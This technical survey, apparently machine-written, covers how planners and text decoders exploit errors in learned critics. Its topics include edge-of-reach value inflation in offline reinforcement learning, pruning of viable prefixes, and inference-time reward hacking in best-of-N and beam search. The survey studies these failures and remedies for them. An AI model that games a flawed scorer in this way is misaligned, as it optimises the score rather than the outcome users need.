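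Many decoders also fall outside the theorem because the sets they choose from contain no open set. A decoder that chooses among 16 finished answers compares a finite set, and one whose only adjustable setting is β can reach only a single curve of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for finite sets and under mild conditions, a reward can differ from the true one without ever reversing its ranking of two policies, but the proof doesn't show how to train such a critic.

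It is more useful to measure how often the critic misranks the options the planner compares, because an error common to all of them doesn't change the planner's choice. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* cites similar evidence that the quality of planning with learned transition models correlated only weakly with their total prediction error, but strongly with their error on the variables that mattered for the decision.

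### Longer rollouts with perfect transitions

In a simulated task, researchers can separate the two errors by replacing the learned transition model with the simulator itself. The robot's planner then has exact transitions, as a text decoder does, so any remaining failure must have another cause.

Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022), in *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion*, did this for a method that uses simulated steps to improve the critic's training targets. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the value estimate for a state is

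r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

The first H terms are rewards from a simulated rollout, and the last is the critic's estimate for the state where the rollout stops. A larger H relies more on the transition model and less on the critic. The team tried rollouts of 1 to 30 steps on five control tasks. With a learned transition model, long rollouts badly hurt performance on two tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the agent failed to solve HalfCheetah with 30-step rollouts. With true dynamics, longer rollouts generally helped, but most of the gain came within the first 5 to 10 steps.

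They concluded that more accurate transition models would make the method more efficient. But a larger follow-up, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), found that even perfect dynamics raised the final result by at most about 20% over an agent that used no simulated steps. Performance peaked at five simulated steps or fewer. A method that took its extra steps from stored real experience did about as well as one that used the learned transition model, and ran up to 15 times faster.

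The follow-up found that longer rollouts made the training targets much more variable, but removing that variability didn't restore the gains. The average target hardly changed with rollout length, so the critic was already about right on average and left little for the rollouts to correct. These agents kept collecting real experience as they learned, so if the critic overrated a state, they would soon have evidence against that estimate. The study excluded methods that train on simulated data as if it were real. Those methods clearly benefit from a perfect transition model.

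### A perfect transition model that made learning fail

Offline reinforcement learning removes that source of correction, because the agent learns from a fixed dataset. According to the usual account, given in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and by Kurutach and colleagues for their robots, the policy exploits the transition model where data is scarce. Methods such as MOPO and MOReL therefore penalise transitions where the learned model's predictions are uncertain, and most methods of this type also keep simulated rollouts short. If the account were complete, a perfect transition model would make the penalties unnecessary.

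Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned dynamics with the true dynamics and changing nothing else. All the penalties then fall to zero, because no uncertainty is left to penalise. The table shows some of their results, on a scale where 100 is about expert performance. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, and RAVL is their own method, described below.

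| Task and data | Penalty method, learned dynamics | Penalty method, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The problem starts at the states where rollouts end. Each rollout starts from a state in the dataset and lasts k steps, typically one or five. Sims and colleagues call a state "edge-of-reach" if rollouts can reach it at step k but no earlier, whatever the policy does. The critic's value for such a state is used in the training target for the state before it, but the agent never acts from the edge-of-reach state, so no update corrects its value. The policy then learns to move toward the edge-of-reach states with the most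 inflated values, and the inflation spreads back to earlier states.

In their runs without a penalty, the critic's values grew beyond 10^10. To produce values that high at a discount factor of 0.99, the transition model would have to predict rewards of about 10^8 per step. The predicted rewards were between 2 and 5 per step, no higher than the true ones, so errors in the transition model can't explain this growth.

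A small experiment confirmed the cause. An agent moved around a plane with exactly known transitions, but its simulated rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. It ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge state. Correcting the values at the edge states, only 0.4% of the states used in training, allowed the agent to learn the task.

RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates in each training target. The critics disagree most at states whose values no update has corrected, so the minimum lowers the values there. RAVL needs no penalty on transitions, and it didn't collapse when the dynamics became exact.

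Sims and colleagues found that MOPO's penalty on transitions tended to be high where their critics disagreed, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets. Uncertainty about transitions and uncertainty about values both grow with distance from the data. The correlations are moderate, but together with the collapse under true dynamics they are good evidence that penalties on transitions worked mainly by accidentally correcting the critic. The team cautions that transition models for these benchmarks are very accurate over short rollouts, so both kinds of error may matter on other tasks.

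Short rollouts are a weaker remedy. They limit errors in the transition model, but they make each estimate depend more on the critic. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also warns that if rollouts are too short, the critic's biases accumulate over a long task.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty and let each rollout continue until the disagreement among 100 transition models exceeded the highest level found on the dataset. Many rollouts ran for hundreds of steps, and the average score on 12 locomotion datasets was 80.1. A stricter cut-off shortened the rollouts and reduced the average to 22.5, and the critic severely overestimated values. The method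 was less successful on a set of maze tasks, where it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best penalised method that used a transition model.

### Which remedies were correcting the critic

The explosion in value estimates that Sims and colleagues describe is unlikely in most text generators, because the critics don't learn from their own estimates. A critic that outputs a probability also can't give a score above 1. The risk returns if developers train the critic to match its own scores for longer prefixes and cut off the training texts before they end.

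Some of the remedies in reinforcement learning act only on the transition model. Ha and Schmidhuber made their simulated game more random, and Kurutach and colleagues switched between several transition models. Neither technique applies to plain text, where there is no learned transition model to change. There is also no need to shorten rollouts to limit transition errors, since the base model's continuations are exact samples of what it would write. The remaining reason to stop early is to save the work of generating and checking the rest.

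Penalties for uncertainty are still worth considering, but they have to be based on uncertainty about the score, measured for example by disagreement among several critics. Transitions in plain text are exact, so a penalty based on uncertainty about them would be zero for every candidate. Fresh training data and limits on the search are also still relevant, because a critic can be wrong about unfamiliar text.

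## Testing whether a decoder is exploiting its critic

In reinforcement learning, researchers detected exploitation by comparing predicted return with actual return. The same comparison works for a text generator and is easier there, because the developer can restart the base model from any prefix. But it has to be made inside the search. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on standard tests may not reflect how useful it is for selecting answers or guiding a search. They also find that many reward models generalise poorly to new subjects, harder questions and unfamiliar styles of reasoning.

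### What to measure

The developer needs problems with known answers that were not in the critic's training data and are about as hard as the ones users will bring. The test varies one search setting, such as the number of candidates per step, and holds the others fixed. Doubling the number of candidates from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on covers a wide range in a few runs. With one candidate, the critic's score can't change which one is picked, so that run measures the base model alone.

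For each setting, the developer records the critic's average score for the chosen texts and the share of problems those texts solve. The true result must come from something the critic did not learn from, such as an answer key, a proof checker or human judges. The developer also records scores for randomly chosen candidates to check whether the critic rates everything too high or too low.

The baseline is repeated sampling from the base model with the same total compute as the decoder. That total covers all the text the base model generates, including candidates the decoder discards, and running the critic. A search with 16 candidates per step is therefore compared with at least 16 complete answers. The baseline also needs a realistic way to choose one answer, such as a majority vote.

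The last task is to sort the failures by cause. For each unsolved problem, the developer looks for the first step after which the decoder held no viable prefix. If none of the candidates at that step was viable, the base model failed to propose one. If some were viable, the critic discarded them. To judge viability, the developer has the base model finish each candidate several times and checks the results against the answer key. With sixteen attempts per candidate, this test will miss 19% of the prefixes from which the base model succeeds one time in ten, and 44% of those from which it succeeds one time in twenty. Some of the critic's mistakes will therefore be wrongly attributed to the base model.

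The search rule can also cause failures. In a counterexample by Rohatgi and colleagues, the critic is exact, but beam search over texts of H tokens still loses every text with the better first token, even if it keeps up to 2^(H/2−1) prefixes. To check for this, the developer can replace the critic's scores with the share of correct completions from each candidate. If a failure persists when these shares are accurate, the critic did not cause it.

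Small test sets can't settle close comparisons. If a decoder solves 70% of 500 problems, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. At the same accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, the standard error is about 8 points.

### Noise, pruning and over-optimisation

People often call any disappointing search result reward hacking, but the test can show three different patterns.

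| Pattern | Critic's score as the search grows | True result as the search grows |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy critic | Rises | Rises, but by less than the score |
| Pruned prefixes | Usually rises | Rises slowly or stalls, while repeated sampling keeps finding new correct answers |
| Over-optimisation | Rises | Peaks, then falls |

A critic that is equally noisy for all candidates produces the optimiser's curse, and searching less would only make the results worse.

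Pruning does harm when the critic ranks viable prefixes too low and the decoder drops them. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) analyses this error for solvers of logic and graph-colouring puzzles. If a checker wrongly rejects viable states with probability α, a solution path with m checks survives with probability (1 − α)^m. With α = 5%, ten checks leave 60% of solution paths intact. If the solver can backtrack, the opposite error, continuing from a dead state, only wastes the work of exploring it. A decoder that keeps a fixed number of prefixes can't backtrack, so keeping a dead prefix may also mean losing a viable one for good.

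Critics also lead decoders to discard text that would have gone on to correct a mistake. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) found that existing critics for data-analysis agents penalised exploration that would have ended in a correct solution. Using one of these critics to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 32.7% to 40.0%, which was no better than a majority vote.

The best-of-N curves in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) show over-optimisation in the strict sense. Reducing search remedies only this pattern.

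Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that a wide search can be harmful even when the noise level is the same for every candidate. They put the largest useful number of candidates at 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is the quality gap between right and wrong candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When Δ equals σ, the limit is below three. But the formula assumes one correct candidate and a growing number of wrong ones, so a random choice also gets worse as the search widens. If the proportion of correct candidates stays the same, equal noise alone doesn't make a wide search worse than a random choice.

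Their experiment is more informative than the formula. They ran the same beam search with three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, and changed only the scorer, using either the language model's own confidence in its text or a process reward model. When the beam width rose from one to four, accuracy under the confidence score changed by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 percentage points for the three models. Under the process reward model, it rose by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. This suggests that the scorer matters more than the search, although the two declines are only about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors.

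Dalal and colleagues also looked at 25 questions that a single sample answered correctly and the wide search got wrong. The wrong solutions consistently scored higher than the correct ones. This is weak evidence of over-optimisation, because a solution chosen through repeated selection among many candidates will usually outscore a single sample, whether or not it is right.

They recommend two quick checks before the full test. The first is to compare beam search of width two with no search on a small set of problems. The second is to look at the margin between the two highest scores, which needs no answer key. In one subject, 44% of choices under the confidence score had a margin below 0.1. A small margin is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove failure, because the two candidates may be equally good.

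### Where repeated sampling overtakes guided search

The most detailed study of the pruning pattern is by Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They used two base models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and two sets of problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems in five levels of difficulty). They fine-tuned each base model on the training problems, then built two kinds of critic from it. They trained one, a value model, on the final results of 50 sampled solutions per GSM8K problem and 100 per MATH problem. They trained the other, a process reward model, on a public set of step labels, which they found noisy and incomplete.

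At every step, their beam search generated eight continuations of each of b partial solutions, then kept the b candidates that the critic scored highest out of the 8b. The team compared the b completed solutions with b solutions from repeated sampling. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, and averaged it over three runs. The table shows guided search's lead in percentage points for DeepSeekMath.

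| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, after training on Levels 1–4 only | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at only four solutions. Guided search fell further behind on harder problems, and further still when training had left out the hardest level. Search is supposed to help most on hard problems, because correct solutions to them are rare.

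Guided search can beat repeated sampling with one answer per problem and lose to it with 32. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. Suppose also that the critic's mistakes depend on the problem, so that guided search always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one answer per problem, guided search solves 30% and the base model solves 10% on average. With 32 answers, guided search still solves 30%, while repeated sampling finds a correct answer to 97%.

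Most of what Yu and colleagues observed is therefore pruning. Guided search's coverage generally continued to rise as it kept more solutions, but more slowly than repeated sampling's. A second experiment comes closer to over-optimisation. When the team kept eight solutions and raised the number of candidates, coverage either did not improve or fell. The highest scores in a pool tend to rise as the pool grows, so falling coverage would fit the strict definition of over-optimisation, but the team did not report the scores.

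The comparison gives both methods the same number of finished solutions, but guided search writes about eight times as much text for each one because it generates eight candidates per step. It wrote about eight answers' worth of text to the baseline's one when it led by 7.0 points on Level 5, and about 256 to the baseline's 32 when it trailed by 23.9 points. If both methods wrote the same amount of text, guided search's coverage would compare even less favourably.

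### Why coverage overstates what users get

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the answers is right. That is the correct measure for proofs in Lean, where a computer can find the valid proof among 32 attempts. A system without a checker has to return one answer, which may be wrong. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is only an upper limit in that case.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared how often a model produces a right answer with how often a selection method picks one. They had a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters write eight answers to each problem in 23 test sets. On average, at least one of the eight was right for 79.8% of problems. The best selection method, which picked the answer whose last step a process reward model scored highest, was right for 72.7%. A majority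 vote was right for 71.4%.

Lucky guesses widen the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answer by inflating coverage. On a set of science questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, coverage was 90.2% and the chosen answer was right 74.0% of the time. Eight random guesses among four options would include the right answer 90% of the time.

Coverage also increases with variety. Guided solutions often share long prefixes, so 32 of them may contain few distinct answers. This lowers their coverage without necessarily reducing the accuracy of the one answer the user sees.

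One study found no sign that guided search falls further behind best-of-N as the search grows, when the measure is accuracy rather than coverage. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, tested two small language models on four sets of mathematics problems with budgets of 16 and 64. Their guided beam search wrote as many candidates per step as best-of-N wrote complete answers, so the two methods produced roughly equal amounts of text. Guided search was less accurate than best-of-N in nine of the 16 comparisons, more accurate in five and equally accurate in two. But when the budget rose from 16 to 64, guided search gained more accuracy than best-of-N in seven of eight cases. Two of the test sets have only 30 problems each, so individual differences are unreliable.

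### How many failures come from selection

Yu and colleagues traced the failures of searches in which the value model chose 8 of 64 prefixes to keep. They judged a prefix viable if at least one of 4 completions was correct on GSM8K, or one of 16 on MATH. Across six combinations of base model and problem set, selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures. In the rest, the base model had not produced a viable candidate. The true share of selection failures may be higher, because some viable prefixes yield no correct answer in so few completions.

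They also tried drawing the eight prefixes at random, with weights of exp(score/temperature). The critic was trained on targets of 0 and 1, so at a temperature of 10 the weights differ by only about 10% and the draw is almost uniform. The random draw still kept at least one viable prefix more often than the critic's top eight did. The improvement was 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH, and 11.2 on Level 5 problems after training on the easier levels. This is probably because the top eight resemble one another, so a single misjudgement can remove every viable prefix.

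This result concerns single selection steps in searches that the critic had guided up to that point, so it doesn't show that a blind search would solve more problems. But it suggests shuffling the critic's scores among the candidates and checking whether the decoder gets worse, a control that takes little compute.

### A lower bound on wrong choices

Joo and Klabjan calculate how often noise alone must lead a decoder to a non-viable prefix. Suppose a step offers n viable and m non-viable candidates. Each candidate's score is the sum of a fixed part, which is its true value plus any systematic bias, and a random error drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let Γ be the largest amount by which any viable candidate's fixed part exceeds any non-viable candidate's.

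Now choose any number λ. The decoder is certain to pick a non-viable candidate if every viable candidate's error is below λ and at least one non-viable candidate's error is above Γ + λ. In that case the non-viable candidate gains more from its error than it lacks in its fixed part, and it outscores them all. Because the errors are independent, the two probabilities multiply:

P(wrong choice) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^n · [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^m]

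Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The inequality holds for every λ, so the strongest version uses the λ that maximizes the right-hand side.

In the ten-step example, suppose that two of the 16 candidates are viable and Γ equals σ, the standard deviation of the noise. The best λ is then about 0.45σ. The first factor is 0.45 and the second is 0.66, so the decoder chooses wrongly at least 30% of the time. The search can't recover from a wrong choice, so if every step offers the same mix of candidates, the probability that the search is still viable after ten steps is at most 0.70^10, or about 3%.

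The bound is loose. If all the viable candidates have the same fixed part, and so do all the non-viable ones, the probability can be calculated directly.

| Gap Γ | Wrong choice per step, lower bound | Wrong choice per step, direct calculation | Viable after ten steps, upper bound | Viable after ten steps, direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.30 | 0.56 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 2σ | 0.07 | 0.19 | 48% | 12% |
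| 3σ | 0.008 | 0.03 | 92% | 73% |

Keeping several prefixes helps because the decoder then loses every viable candidate only if at least that many non-viable ones outscore them all. If the decoder keeps the best four of the 16, the lower bound at a gap of 1σ falls from 0.30 to 0.07.

Guided search may still be worth using despite these figures. A random choice from the same 16 candidates would be wrong 87.5% of the time. Repeated sampling with the same compute would produce 16 complete answers, and the chance that at least one stayed viable for ten steps would be about one in 67 million.

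A gap of one standard deviation also implies that the problem is hard. In the example, the critic's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the critic's scores are unbiased estimates of the probability of success, non-viable candidates have an average score of 0, so a gap of 0.1 means that even the best candidate succeeds only one time in ten. A candidate with a true probability of 0.60 would average six standard deviations higher than a non-viable one and would almost never lose to it.

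The base model also limits the search. If each of the 16 candidates is viable independently with probability 1/8, for an average of two per step, then 12% of steps have no viable candidate. Even with a perfect critic, 72% of ten-step searches would fail.

### Are the errors independent?

Continuations of the same prefix tend to share errors, and the bound doesn't account for this. Joo and Klabjan say they assumed independent normal errors to make the mathematics tractable, and that this assumption doesn't cover every kind of error. They address related errors separately, with a remedy that favours varied prefixes.

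Correlated errors can make the bound too pessimistic or too optimistic. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all 16 candidates, the effective σ halves, a gap of 1σ becomes 2σ, and the lower bound drops from 0.30 to 0.07. But if the 14 non-viable candidates all make the same plausible mistake, and the critic overrates them by exactly the size of the gap, its choice is no better than random. More candidates won't help, because most of them will repeat the mistake.

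A critic that outputs a probability can't make the rare, very large errors that occur under a normal distribution, and when there are many candidates, those errors determine which one is selected.

The claim that one wrong choice is fatal is harder to defend than the noise model. Joo and Klabjan call a prefix viable if any correct solution begins with it. A language model can write a wrong step and then start again, so under this definition almost every prefix that leaves room for another attempt is viable. In practice, one has to set a threshold for viability, such as one success in 16 completions, and a bad choice then lowers the chance of success without reducing it to zero.

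Their own experiment supports this. They added random noise to the critic's scores on 100 MATH problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 3.0, which they describe as extreme, reduced the accuracy of ordinary guided beam search by 17% of its original level. If the search could not recover from most wrong choices, that much noise should have ruined far more solutions. So the bound is best read as a warning about problems with few viable candidates and little chance to recover from a mistake.

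### Tree search with a process reward model

Cinquin and colleagues extended the comparison to methods other than beam search. They used one base model and its matching process reward model, both with 7 billion parameters, and counted all the text each method generated.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 answers | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best of 8 answers, by score of the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
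| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search keeping 4 prefixes, by cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

No form of tree search beat best-of-8 on average, and most used far more compute. Beam search generated about two and a half times as much text, and Monte Carlo tree search eleven times as much. The decoder from the ten-step example, which keeps only the best candidate at each step, did no better with 20 candidates than with 6. The change of 0.4 points is too small to count as over-optimisation, so it seems the critic's scores contained no more useful information.

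The result for Monte Carlo tree search depends heavily on one test set, the MMLU science questions, where tree search scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, tree search would have averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%, so the extra text would still have raised the average by only 0.4 points.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the poor results to the critic's scores becoming less reliable further from the end of a solution. The correlation between score and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because an early prefix leaves more of the solution undecided, and even an exact critic's scores would correlate less with the final result. The decline therefore doesn't show how much of the problem is due to critic error. The correlation was also lower on test sets unlike the critic's training data, which is stronger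 evidence of a fault in the critic. The study tested only one pair of models, and the team expects the same result only for critics with similar weaknesses.

### DeepSeek's failed attempts

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first widely used reasoning model, describes two approaches that the company tried and abandoned. This negative result is well known, but both attempts concerned training, so they provide less evidence about decoding than people sometimes assume.

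The first was to train with a process reward model. The developers found it hard to define what counts as a step and to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling was too slow to scale. They also write that a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra resources. They concluded that the process reward model's benefit was small compared with the computation it added to large-scale reinforcement learning. They still considered such a critic good at ranking finished answers and helpful for guided search.

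The other was Monte Carlo tree search with a value model. The plan was to find solutions by search, train both the language model and the critic on them, and repeat, as DeepMind's AlphaZero had done for board games. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, so the developers capped how far the search could extend each node, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also could not train a critic precise enough to keep improving the language model. They still found that tree search with an already trained critic can improve results when the model is used.

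The appendix gives no figures for either attempt, and the developers caution that these failures don't prove the approaches unworkable. Other figures in the report show how little a critic can add when the base model is strong. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a single answer from *DeepSeek-R1* was right 79.8% of the time, and a majority vote raised this to 86.7%. At least one of 64 answers was right for 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect critic choosing among them would have solved one more problem than the vote.

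## Training the critic on the text that the search reaches

A critic trained on the base model's own samples has learned from few of the prefixes that a strong search selects, and its errors do the most damage on those prefixes. Robotics researchers had the same problem with transition models and often dealt with it by collecting more data. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020), which draws on work with real robots, recommends collecting more real data and retraining the transition model when the planner exploits an error.

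### Plan, act, add the data, refit

The procedure resembles DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method for training a policy to imitate an expert. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the learner acts, the expert gives the correct action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. A learner trained only on the expert's runs gets no practice in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

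Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended DAgger to planning with a learned transition model. In each round, the planner finds a good policy under the current transition model and the robot carries it out. The algorithm then adds the new transitions to the data from earlier rounds and fits the next transition model to the whole dataset. Half of each round's data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as flights by an expert pilot.

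They also show why one batch of data isn't enough. Let c(π) be the largest factor by which a policy π visits any state and action more often than the exploration data does. Let ε be the transition model's average error on the data collected, and H a constant that depends on the range of costs and the discount factor. If the planning itself is exact, the learned policy π̂ costs more than any rival π′ by at most

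½ · (c(π̂) + c(π′)) · H · ε with a single batch

c(π′) · H · ε with repeated rounds, for the best policy found

Repeated rounds remove the factor for the learned policy. That factor is the dangerous one because the planner chooses π̂ after the data is collected and favors states where the transition model underestimates the cost. In the ten-step example, the equivalent factor for a critic trained on base-model samples can reach 16^10.

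The guarantee is useful only if some transition model of the chosen type fits the combined data well. If none does, the training error will be high, so we can detect the problem. If the model is trained on only a single batch, however, the training error can be low even when the policy is bad.

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to fly circles with its nose pointing inward. The loop worked with all three sources of exploration data. In each of two hovering tests, the single-batch method worked with only one of the three. An older algorithm that used expert data only in the first round improved and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of exploration data in later rounds.

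Exploration data matters for text too. When the critic overrates a prefix, the decoder continues from it, and the result provides evidence of the error. No such evidence appears when the critic underrates a viable prefix, because the decoder drops it. Yu and colleagues traced most search failures to viable prefixes that were discarded this way, so the training data should include some candidates that the decoder rejected.

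### Repairing a transition model without new experience

Sometimes nobody can collect more experience, because it would be too dangerous or too expensive. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use comparisons instead. A labeller compares two simulated transitions, A and B, and picks the more realistic one. Training then adjusts the transition model to fit the labels under the rule

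P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

where ℓ is the log-probability that the transition model gives a transition. RENEW asks more often about states where several transition models disagree.

On ten-by-ten mazes, RENEW used 1,600 labels to raise the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of labels spread evenly over the states raised it to 93.2%. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the pretrained transition model, while evenly spread labels made it worse. But each label is a comparison that carries little information, and without pretraining, RENEW needed around a million labels to match what 1,000 observed transitions achieved. The labels also came from a program that knew the true dynamics, and the main tests measured prediction errors rather than how well an agent planned afterwards.

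Suppose a faulty transition model lets an agent walk through a wall. A labeller asked which route is better may choose the one through the wall because it is shorter, and the label then reinforces the fault. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore ask labellers which route is more realistic. Plain text has no transition model to repair, but the wording of the labeller's question matters there too.

### Where fresh data fell short

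In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), the planner improves a sequence of actions by gradient descent through the transition model. On a maze task, the predicted distance to the goal fell while the real distance did not. The team ran the planner's action sequences in the true simulator and retrained the model on the outcomes, as in DAgger, but planning did not improve. Planning improved when they trained the model on inputs with small changes chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible. Their analysis suggests that the problem was rough gradients, which retraining on the planner's own sequences hardly smoothed.

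This is only weak evidence against retraining a text critic, because most decoders choose among samples rather than following gradients, and a sampling-based planner in the same maze showed almost no gap between predicted and real distance.

TD-MPC2 is more worrying because its critics can overestimate value even though it constantly retrains on its planner's data. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' estimates with the returns that TD-MPC2's policy network earned. The estimates were 15% too high for the one-legged Hopper, 231% too high for a trotting dog and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61 controls. Spieler and Behnke later found a smaller gap for a running dog, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

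Lin and colleagues blame the mismatch between the planner that collects the data and the policy network that the critics evaluate. They illustrate it with a small map that has two starting points, left and right, and two end states, one of which the critic overrates. When the planner starts on the left, it always reaches the better end state, so it never visits the overrated one and the error remains. When it starts on the right, the same error leads it to the wrong end state. A policy that simply followed the critic would have visited the overrated state and corrected the estimate.

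Their remedy keeps the policy network close to the planner. The network normally learns to maximize estimated value plus a bonus for randomness. They add the term λ · log μ(a|s) to this objective, where μ is the planner's recorded distribution over actions and λ is the term's weight. This reduced the overestimation in all four tasks they checked. It also more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid tasks, but helped only slightly on seven other tasks. On two tasks, a network trained only to imitate the planner did nearly as well.

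### A target that doesn't move

A text critic can avoid this mismatch without changing any policy. Under the KL-regularised objective, the exact value of a prefix in units of reward is β · log V(s), where V(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations. This value doesn't depend on the decoder. The training method in *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on this fact, which requires deterministic transitions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the critic usually estimates the return of the current policy, so the correct value changes whenever the policy improves. For text, if the base model finishes a prefix correctly 45% of the time, that figure stays correct however the decoder reached the prefix and however often the critic is retrained.

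When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and p is the base model's chance of success from the prefix s, the value is

β · log V(s) = β · log(1 − p + p · exp(1/β))

The critic therefore only has to learn p, and an operator can change β later without retraining it.

Retraining the critic changes which prefixes the guided decoder visits, so the method collects new training texts with the current decoder in each round. For each text, it picks a random switching point. The guided decoder writes up to that point, the base model writes the rest, and a checker or reward model scores the result. The method labels every prefix from the switching point onward with that score. It leaves earlier prefixes unlabeled because the guided decoder wrote part of what follows them. The critic then trains on the data from all rounds.

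These labels avoid the optimiser's curse because they come from new completions, whose results don't depend on the score that selected the prefix. In the ten-step example, the decoder chose a candidate with a score of 0.63 and a true probability of success of 0.45. New completions from that candidate succeed 45% of the time on average, so retraining on them lowers its score.

Training on guided texts can make the critic's estimates much more accurate. Suppose a certain type of prefix appears in one in 1,000 base-model texts but in one in five guided texts, and the base model completes it successfully half the time. Ten thousand base-model texts contain about ten examples, and an estimate of the success rate from ten has a standard deviation of 0.16. Ten thousand guided texts contain about 2,000 examples, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. A decoder using the retrained critic may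 then select another type of prefix that is rare in the training data, so one round of retraining may not be enough.

The method also avoids the mismatch in TD-MPC2, because the developer can run the base model from the prefix and observe exactly what the critic should predict.

On grade-school mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues' method achieved higher accuracy than Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding, with a smaller KL divergence from the base model. But Zhou and colleagues' method also uses the exact value instead of the average reward, and a different training loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data. In an artificial path-finding task, controlled decoding did about as well as their method, although its critic had trained only on base-model samples.

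### Retraining over several rounds

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests repeated retraining most directly. In the first round, the base model writes four texts per prompt, a learned reward model scores them, and the critic learns to predict the final score from every prefix. In the second round, the decoder guided by that critic writes the texts, and the scoring and training repeat.

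They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, multi-turn dialogue and instruction following. The table shows the average reward on the first two tasks for a beam search that applies the critic after each block of text.

| Critic | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer reward model applied to prefixes | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| Regression on final scores, as in *FUDGE* | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Critic trained partly on its own later estimates | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
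| Liu and colleagues, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round of training raised the reward by 0.3 in dialogue but by only 0.05 in summarisation, where the unguided base model scored 3.2. A third round in dialogue raised the reward only slightly, to 3.15. The second round also gave the critic more data, which could explain part of its benefit. But raising the number of first-round samples from four to five per prompt helped only a little, so the source of the new text probably mattered more than the amount.

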